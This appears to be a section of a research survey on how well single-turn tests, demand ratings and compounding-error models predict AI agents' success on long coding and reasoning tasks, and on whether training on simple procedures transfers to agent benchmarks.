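An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model, but a single-turn question tests only the model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend the Rasch model by giving each part its own ability. The chance that an agent completes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ + θₛ − β))),

where θₘ is the ability of the model, θₛ that of the scaffold, and β the difficulty of the task. For example, a model with ability 1 in a scaffold with ability 0.5 has a 50% chance on a task of difficulty 1.5. In a scaffold with ability −0.5, the same model's chance falls to 27%.

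Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, so Ge and colleagues could combine results from four coding benchmarks. To predict the difficulty of tasks no agent has attempted, they had a language model rate each task on 15 features, such as how much specialised knowledge it requires. They also tried *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text.

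Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the predictor ranks every success above every failure. The baseline uses simple averages, such as an agent's overall success rate. The upper bound comes from fitting the statistical model to all the results, including those it is meant to predict.

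| What the predictor has not seen | Benchmark | Baseline | Best prediction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| The tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| The pairing of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The pairing of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
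| The whole benchmark | GSO (making software faster) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

For new pairings of a known model and a known scaffold, the predictions close at least 80% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound. For a new benchmark they close less than 40%, even though the other three benchmarks also test agents on software tasks. So even among coding tasks, predicting how an agent will do on familiar tasks is much easier than predicting which tasks in a new benchmark will be hard.

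A task's description doesn't fully reveal its difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based only on the bug report gave an AUC of 0.79, which rose to 0.85 when the rater also saw the correct fix, the tests and the state of the repository. This fits the bug in the first section, where the fix took one line and most of the work went into finding it.

The method can't handle a model or scaffold missing from the data, so it can't replace a test of a newly released model, but it can shorten a test of a new pairing of a known model and a known scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, its prediction of such a pairing's ability before any testing was about as accurate as an estimate from ten random tasks. Ge and colleagues caution that adding the model's and scaffold's abilities may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

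### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales to show why it is hard, which a single difficulty value can't do. Each scale currently runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and its volume. Ten easy additions need no more arithmetic skill than one, but they have a higher volume and, if all ten have to be right, more chances for error. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

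A language model assigns the ratings according to written instructions, so a new question can be rated before any AI model attempts it. The evaluator then estimates a model's ability on each scale from how its success rate falls as the demand rises. In Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' illustration, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, even though its ability on the third is more than enough.

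Such a profile comes closer than PACE to testing whether an ability is necessary, because it specifies which ability a question requires and how much of it. An evaluator could check whether models that fail questions at level 2 on a scale ever pass questions at level 4. But the predictions come from a random forest, which learns from past results how the ratings relate to success and can predict success for a model that doesn't meet every demand.

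Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained one such predictor for each of 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from a question's text, and with a random forest that used word embeddings. The table gives each method's average AUC, with more weight on stronger models:

| Predictor | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
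|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The three methods predict about equally well on familiar tasks, but predictions from the demand ratings worsen least on new benchmarks. Predictions for reasoning models worsened more than average. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the score for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models.

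*Scales++* (2025), a method for shortening benchmarks, chooses a small set of questions using ratings that GPT-4o assigns on 16 of these scales.

The 2025 study used only text questions, so it doesn't show whether demand profiles can forecast agent scores. The closest evidence comes from Ge and colleagues, whose predictor for new benchmarks also relied on a language model's ratings and reached an AUC of 0.70 to 0.74. But they estimated the agents' abilities from other agent tasks. None of these studies used a model's profile on single-turn questions to predict which agent tasks the model would complete.

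## Why can competence at each step fail to add up to success on a long task?

A long task gives a model more chances to fail than a short one, even if none of its steps is harder. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
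|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from setting pⁿ equal to ½, which gives n = ln(½) / ln(p). When p is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. Two models that score 99% and 99.9% on a simple test differ by less than a point, but the second can complete tasks ten times as long.

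Under these assumptions, a simple test with enough items would rank models correctly on long tasks, but forecasting their scores would be much harder. If a model makes one error on a 1,000-item test, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the task length at which its success rate falls to half could be anywhere from about 120 to 27,000 steps.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

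Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models stay accurate when a task requires no planning or prior knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, which a one-turn test would not have shown. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69. Reaching it by turn 15 means its accuracy averaged at most 95.5% per turn, so it must have dropped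 after the nearly perfect first turn.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Even with a fully correct record, many models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, presumably because of the longer text. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did. Very large models had almost no trouble with the longer text, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning* and suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text the way it has been going.

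The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of errors as after a correct one, possibly because they worked out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers.

In a final experiment, models received many words at once and had to give the total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words at which each model was right at least 80% of the time:

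| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. On that assumption, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by 0.18 points per step, but GPT-5 manages 18 times as many steps. These models are more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence about current limits.

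Sinha and colleagues write that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world tasks. They found self-conditioning on agent benchmarks, including GAIA, but didn't compare models' running-total scores with their agent scores. Improvement on the task also probably isn't necessary for an agent that can run code, because a short program would do the adding.

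### Less thought for each question

A model's accuracy can also fall when the steps are unrelated. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that each model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several of them in one prompt. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5's per-question accuracy fell by about seven points when it had to answer ten at a time.

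Some drop would be expected anyway, since a model can get three out of three by luck. Li and colleagues allowed for that by remeasuring single-question accuracy in fresh runs. The loss also depends on which questions are selected and how many are in each prompt. With the whole set of science questions and six per prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points.

Among models whose reasoning could be read, the amount of reasoning per question fell as prompts contained more questions. With k questions in the prompt, it was typically about k^−0.54 times the amount for a single question, so each of ten questions got about 29% as much. All questions lost roughly the same share of reasoning, but accuracy fell most on those that had needed the most reasoning when asked alone, and it didn't fall on those that needed almost none. A model may therefore reason less about a question inside a larger task than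 about the same question in a simple test, in which case the test will overestimate its accuracy on that question in the larger task.

If accuracy changes from step to step, the chance of success is the product of the accuracies at each step instead of pⁿ. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which the chance of failing a step depends on how much text the agent has accumulated and how much it is allowed to think. Even a slow decline in accuracy can greatly reduce the chance of success. If a model's error rate is 0.02% on the first step and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each step after that, it will complete 100 steps only 36% of the time, compared with the 98% we would predict from its first-step accuracy of 99.98%.

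### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Ord (2025) noticed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results roughly fit the pⁿ formula if n counts minutes of human work instead of steps. An agent would then have a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute's worth of work, and its success rate would halve each time the task grew by a fixed number of minutes.

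If an agent's hazard rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes. A constant hazard rate then predicts 80% success at 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15, and 99% success at 51 seconds. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

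In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the claim. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, s sets the time scale, and k describes how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant; below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people.

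The choice of curve matters most when estimating which tasks an agent can do with high reliability. For an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a constant hazard predicts 99% success on 52-second tasks, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts it only on three-second tasks. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a task length for 99% success about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task can be if an agent has to succeed 99% of the time.

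A k below 1 also doesn't show that the hazard falls within any one task. Suppose an agent's half-life is constant at 15 minutes on half of the tasks and at 240 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. Squaring that gives 20% for two-hour tasks, but the true figure is 36%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier group. The hazard appears to fall even though it is constant in every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

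Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve with k below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. Repeated runs of the same task help separate hard tasks from bad luck. Zhao used such runs in METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls, and some evidence that it rises for the strongest agents. But this reading assumes that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a ten-minute task.

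That assumption failed in Zhao's own experiments. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to update a number repeatedly, at each step multiplying it by one listed value and adding another. Each of the 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

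In a follow-up, most of this loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 31.5 points on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps.

The simple formula pⁿ still describes many tasks fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs of varying length and finds that pⁿ fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success tends to stay high up to a certain length and then drop sharply, so testing only shorter tasks would not have revealed the drop.

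### Recovering from mistakes

An agent that notices and repairs mistakes can do better than pⁿ. If it errs on a fraction e of steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is e(1 − r). A model with 99% accuracy per step that repairs nine errors out of ten does as well as one with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. A procedural test that counts any wrong intermediate step as a failure measures e but not r, so it could rank these two models far apart even though they would do equally well on a long task.

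Recovery may be one reason people's success falls more slowly with task length. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggests people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but averaging over people of different ability would also slow the decline.

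Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with those of a later model. The later model adapted much better after a mistake, while the older one more often repeated actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

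In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic submit answers repeatedly within a run, with or without telling them whether each answer was correct. Success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam compared with the first submission.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Feedback mattered less on SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent can check its work by running the code it has changed. The gain there was 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

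These gains are generous estimates of recovery, because a run counted as successful if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the last submission lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct fix kept it. Models also can't recover from mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting a file that has no backup.

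### Finding the facts before using them

A larger task may also contain kinds of steps that a simple test does not cover. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GSM-Agent* with the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. They split each problem into a question and the facts needed to answer it, wrote a separate document around each fact, and put all 32,315 documents into one database. The model saw only the question and had to find the facts with a search tool that returned five documents at a time.

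The arithmetic was unchanged, and they kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when it had the right documents. These are the results for five of the 12 models, on a sample of 100 problems:

| Model | Problems solved | All documents found | Average number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 53% | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 52% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 42% | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 22% | 1.9 |
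| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 8% | 0.9 |

GPT-5 scored about 33 points lower when it had to search for the documents than when they were in its prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 lost up to 80 points. Both must therefore have scored close to 100% with the documents, so the ordinary version of the test would have shown little difference between them. Arithmetic skill was not enough, because the agent also had to recognise what was missing, choose search terms and decide when it had enough information. DeepSeek-V3 often answered without searching.

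Poor searching may not explain all of the loss. Every model failed on the same 12% of the problems, and some of these may have had documents that were almost impossible to find by searching. But GPT-5 solved at least 15% of problems without finding every document, so it must sometimes have guessed or inferred a missing fact.

Zhu and colleagues grouped the documents by topic and traced each agent's path through them. Agents that returned more often to topics they had left solved more problems. This correlation could reflect general ability, since stronger models searched more in every way, so the researchers added a tool that encouraged agents to go back. The tool raised scores more than forcing agents to make additional searches did, which is better evidence that going back helps.

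Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, did roughly the reverse by reducing the planning an agent has to do. Their system supplies a written procedure, such as choosing an outbound flight, then a return flight, then a place to stay. It shows the model one subtask at a time and checks the result before moving on. With procedures written by people, models with 20 or 70 billion parameters could outperform a 120-billion-parameter model without a procedure. Procedures written by a language model helped less. The experiment changes the plan, the amount of text the model sees and the checking all at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the plan alone.

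### Calculating the whole from its parts

If an agent almost never completes a dangerous task, evaluators would need a great many runs to measure how often it succeeds. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried to get around this by dividing tasks into *milestones*. An evaluator starts the agent from a point where the earlier milestones are already complete, measures how often it reaches the next one, and multiplies the rates:

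P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given M₁ to Mₙ₋₁).

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent reaches each 10% of the time, for an overall success rate of 1%. If we estimate that rate from 100 full runs, we have a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and the standard error is one percentage point. Running each milestone 100 times instead reduces the standard error to 0.43 points at about the same total cost.

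Unlike pⁿ, this formula lets the success rate differ from one milestone to the next. It is exact if the only way to complete the task is to pass the milestones in order. But most tasks can be done in several ways, and the formula counts only successes by the planned route. If an agent succeeds by that route in 30% of runs and by some other route in another 20%, the formula gives 30% when the real rate is 50%.

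Other researchers compared the method's estimates with the results of 100 full runs on each of ten small agent tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. When they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the actual success rate fell within the estimate's margin of error on nine of the ten tasks. When they looked only at the final result, as an evaluator normally would, the actual rate fell outside that margin on seven tasks. The estimates tended to be too low, which is worse than being too high when testing for a dangerous ability.

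In one task, the agent's few successful solutions to the first milestone were poor and made the next milestone harder. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised the estimated success rate to 4.3%, although the real rate was 1%.

Testing subtasks separately can also make the estimate too high because, as Zhao found, a model may do better on a step when it isn't given the rest of the task. The two biases can partly cancel, but an evaluator can't know by how much without running the whole task.

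For milestones the agent never reached, DeepMind had an expert choose among several actions the model proposed, then converted the amount of help into a probability of success. Even accepting the model's first suggestion halves the estimate, so adding ten trivial steps to a task would divide the estimate by 1,024, even if the agent never failed any of them. The researchers who checked these methods found that only full runs gave reliable estimates, and they advised against basing critical decisions on the other methods.

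### Smooth averages over uneven tasks

Even an accurate average over tasks can mislead. Suppose an agent averages 99% accuracy per step, with 98% on half the tasks and 100% on the other half. If each task has 100 steps, the agent will succeed on 57% of tasks, compared with 37% if its accuracy were 99% on every task.

The same problem arises when evaluators forecast what an agent could do with a larger token budget. Average success on agent tasks tends to rise by about the same amount each time that budget is multiplied by ten. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that an agent's success on a single task instead follows an S-shaped curve, with most of the rise in a fairly narrow range of budgets.

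An agent might begin to solve four tasks at around 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million tokens, respectively. Its average score would rise by 25 points with each tenfold increase in budget, although no single task would improve steadily. Extending this trend to 100 million tokens would be a mistake, because the agent would already have solved all four tasks. If there were a fifth, results on the first four would be of little help in predicting when the agent would solve it.

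Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict from older models' results which new tasks newer models would solve. Twenty runs, each cut off at one million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but not to show which further tasks they would solve. The full evaluation used five runs of each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run.

McFadyen and colleagues also looked at individual tasks and found that newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones couldn't and by solving tasks more consistently. Newer models used fewer tokens on only four of the six benchmarks. A higher average score can therefore come from greater consistency on familiar tasks, success on new ones, or both. Tests limited to tasks that earlier models could already do are likely to show only the gain in consistency.

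### Must an agent have every skill?

The pⁿ formula treats a task as a chain that breaks at its weakest point. Psychometricians call a model of this kind *conjunctive*, or non-compensatory, because strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another. If a task requires careful rule-following (θ₁) and fault diagnosis (θ₂), and these succeed or fail independently, the chance of success is a product:

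P = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ₁)) × 1 / (1 + exp(−θ₂)).

In a *compensatory* model the abilities add up before the conversion into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ + θ₂))).

Here are two invented AI models with the same total ability:

| Rule-following θ₁ | Diagnosis θ₂ | Success if both are required | Success if they compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 26% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 53% | 88% |

In the conjunctive model, good rule-following is necessary for success on the whole task. An agent that carries out the rule-following part correctly 5% of the time (θ₁ = −3) can't complete the whole task more than 5% of the time, however good it is at diagnosis. In the compensatory model, the same agent would succeed 88% of the time if its diagnosis ability were 5. Good rule-following isn't sufficient in either model, because success also depends on diagnosis.

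Whether a conjunctive or compensatory model fits a task depends partly on the agent's tools. GSM-Agent is close to conjunctive, because an agent can't reliably add up prices it hasn't found. Tower of Hanoi is conjunctive if the agent has to write out every move, but in Lawsen's experiment programming skill could make up for unreliable execution. The ability to repair errors similarly compensates for making them.

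Ordinary benchmark results will rarely settle the question, because most AI models are good at both skills or bad at both, so the two formulas give similar rankings. Evaluators can learn more by doing one part of the task for the models, such as handing correct search results to agents that misuse tools. If both skills are required, success should rise to the level of the other skill, as it did when models received the GSM-Agent documents in their prompts. If success hardly changes, the models must already have had another way to do that part.

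## Does training on simple procedures improve performance on complex tasks?

Scores on simple and complex tests can correlate because both depend on something else, such as a model's size. Researchers can check for this by training a model on simple tasks alone and then retesting it on complex ones. The model's size and earlier training stay the same, so any real gain must come from the training on simple tasks, though the model may not have learned the skill those tasks were meant to teach. A lack of gain is harder to interpret, because a model that already has a skill won't benefit much from more practice, even if complex tasks depend on that skill.

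Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Problem generators suit this method because they come with programs that check the answers.

### Gains on mathematics, coding and logic questions

Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on parts of Reasoning Gym, their library of problem generators. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added 35 kinds of logic puzzle to a larger model's training on mathematics and code. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 400 kinds of generated problem, which became harder as the model improved. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 100 text-based games with randomly generated starting situations.

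| Study | Model | Training tasks | Target | Gain in points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Algorithmic tasks | Generated algebra tasks | 29.1 | Same model before training |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Generated mathematics | MATH | 9.7 | Same model before training |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Generated mathematics | MATH | 1.1 | Same model before training |
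| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Puzzles, mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.2 | Training on mathematics and code only |
| Zeng and colleagues | ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 400 kinds of problem | Average of six tests | 2.9 | More training on its original data |
| Zeng and colleagues | OpenThinker3-1.5B | 400 kinds of problem | Average of six tests | About 2 | Training on mathematics problems |
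| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 100 games | Reasoning Gym | 1.2 | Training on 100 mathematics problems |

None of these targets is an agent benchmark. The largest gains come from comparisons with the same model before training, which can't show whether the simple tasks helped more than other training would have. When the comparison model received other training instead, the gains were only about one to three points. A small gain over mathematics training is still notable when many of the target questions are mathematical. Zeng and colleagues got their 2.9 points with less than a third of the comparison model's computing time.

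Some gains also reflect overlap between training and test tasks. Adding puzzles to the training raised the score of Liu and colleagues' model by ten points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a logic benchmark, but they had based some of the puzzles on tasks from that benchmark. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the gain was 1.3 points, equivalent to less than half a problem.

*Enigmata* (Chen, He et al., 2025) also reports that training on 36 kinds of puzzle improved mathematical reasoning. However, the project page describes a training mixture that included mathematics problems, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the puzzles.

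The variety of problems seems to matter more than the amount of practice. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem and tested them on 50 other kinds. Training on more kinds consistently led to higher scores, even though a single generator can supply unlimited problems of one kind.

### Little sign of transfer to agent benchmarks

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested their games-trained model on repository bugs:

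| Test | Before training | After training | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 56.0% | 63.5% | 6.6 to 8.3 |
| MathArena (competition mathematics) | 78.6% | 78.4% | −2.5 to 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.6% | 7.2% | −4.8 to 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (576 tasks) | 8.0% | 8.9% | −1.6 to 3.3 |

The model improved at generated reasoning problems it hadn't trained on, but not measurably at fixing bugs. A modest benefit is still possible on SWE-bench Pro, where a gain of 3.3 points would be large for a model that starts at 8%. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, since there was only one run. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite a more positive earlier finding from lmgame-Bench that training on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping task for agents.

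Training on synthetic tasks helps agents when the tasks involve acting as an agent. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone raised scores on three tool-use benchmarks, while training only on code and search did not. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) found gains on two such benchmarks after training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on synthetic tool-use tasks. However, these tasks aren't simple procedures, and some of DeepSeek's were difficult even for leading models.

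Realistic practice can have much larger effects. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks that experts had written for their company, Surge AI. Its scores rose on all six agent benchmarks they tried. For example, it improved from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These gains can't be fairly compared with the results of the games experiment, because the models differ so much in size.

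The failures before training suggest why practice on simple steps might not have been enough. On DeepSWE, a benchmark in which models add features to software, the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the failures Mehta and colleagues read, the model had dropped a requirement, broken something that worked, or tested its code too narrowly. Training on simple tasks may help more when it targets such a weakness. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which single-turn training on following constraints raised models' scores for retaining instructions through a conversation by 22.1 points.

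### From easy questions to hard ones and back

Training on easy questions may also help with harder ones of the same type. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. If that held generally, developers could avoid the cost of writing and checking difficult training examples.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer. They measured difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to leaderboard results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. They sorted each dataset's questions into ten groups from easiest to hardest, trained a model on the answers to one group, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

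Models improved most on questions close in difficulty to those they had trained on. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the easiest group of MMLU-Pro questions helped it with neighbouring groups, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. Transfer from hard to easy questions was also limited. After training on the hardest BIG-Bench Hard questions, the same model did worse on easy ones than it had before training. On GSM8K, the gains extended across a wider range of difficulty for Qwen2.5 models, but not for Llama models.

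The choice of difficulty measure may explain part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, who relied partly on human judgments. In Kordi and colleagues' data, most human measures of difficulty had little relation to difficulty for models. A "hard" set chosen by people can therefore contain many questions that are easy for models, which would make transfer from easy to hard look better than it is.

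Kordi and colleagues' results are less certain for the smaller datasets. One of them, MuSR, has 756 questions split into groups of about 76, so a model's accuracy on one group has a standard error of up to six percentage points. They trained their models to reproduce given answers, and reinforcement learning may transfer differently. They cite one reinforcement-learning study that found training on easy tasks alone can beat training on all tasks, and another that found the hardest examples work best.

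In all these studies, models answer even the hard questions in a single turn, so even good transfer between difficulty levels wouldn't show that training on short tasks prepares a model for long ones.

### What a gain may consist of

Training can raise scores by teaching a model to format its answers correctly. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the early rise in reward to learning the required format, which was itself rewarded. Liu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on puzzles alone. It scored 13.4 points higher than its base model on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but 0.2 points lower than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had trained from the same base model to follow instructions. Much of the gain could therefore have come from learning to answer questions at all.

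Training also changes how long models reason. Liu and colleagues' model came to write about 4,000 tokens per answer as it trained, and longer reasoning can help with many kinds of problem. In the games experiment, answers on Reasoning Gym shortened from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, and the share that hit the length limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%. If all the cut-off answers were wrong, accuracy among finished answers fell from 72% to 68%. The model may not have become worse at reasoning, since the additional answers it finished were probably to harder problems. But finishing in time may account for much of its improvement. It can't be the only reason the games-trained model beat the ones trained on mathematics and code, because those models also learned to finish more often.

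A third possibility is that the model becomes more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tried to rule this out by counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of puzzle and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems:

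| Stage of training | Problems solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16% |
| After copying a stronger model's puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

The last two rows are alternatives that both start from the model in the second row. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that training made new problems solvable, but 32 attempts aren't enough to establish that. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. Raising its success rate to 5% increases that chance to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem.

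The first seven points may come from the stronger model's way of reasoning rather than from the puzzles. After training on the stronger model's solutions, the weaker model began to check its work and try out guesses on mathematics problems, which it had rarely done before. A control trained on the stronger model's solutions to a different kind of task would help separate these two explanations.

Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the average length of the longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking from 3.2 steps to 6.6. It also cut guessing by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus for unusual solutions largely restored both, and the model trained with it solved more problems even though its runs were shorter, so longer runs can't fully explain the improvement. Training on puzzles might harm an agent if it makes the model less likely to abandon a failing approach,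 but this study didn't test agents.

The clearest claim that training produced a wholly new skill rests on very little data. Stojanovski and colleagues' model went from 0% to 3.3% on a game it hadn't trained on, which is about five correct answers in 150. Training on games also raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, although it learned little about the games themselves. The algebra gain therefore probably came from learning something more general, such as how to work through a problem or format an answer.

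### When developers train on the proxy

Liu and colleagues' results include a case in which puzzle scores stopped tracking mathematics scores once a model had trained on the puzzles' generators. All four models here derive from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | New puzzles from the generators | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.6% | 68.6% | 4.5% |
| Instruct version | 12.0% | 82.2% | 10.0% |
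| DeepSeek's R1-Distill version | 33.0% | 94.3% | 72.6% |
| Version trained on the puzzles | 52.9% | 82.0% | 19.6% |

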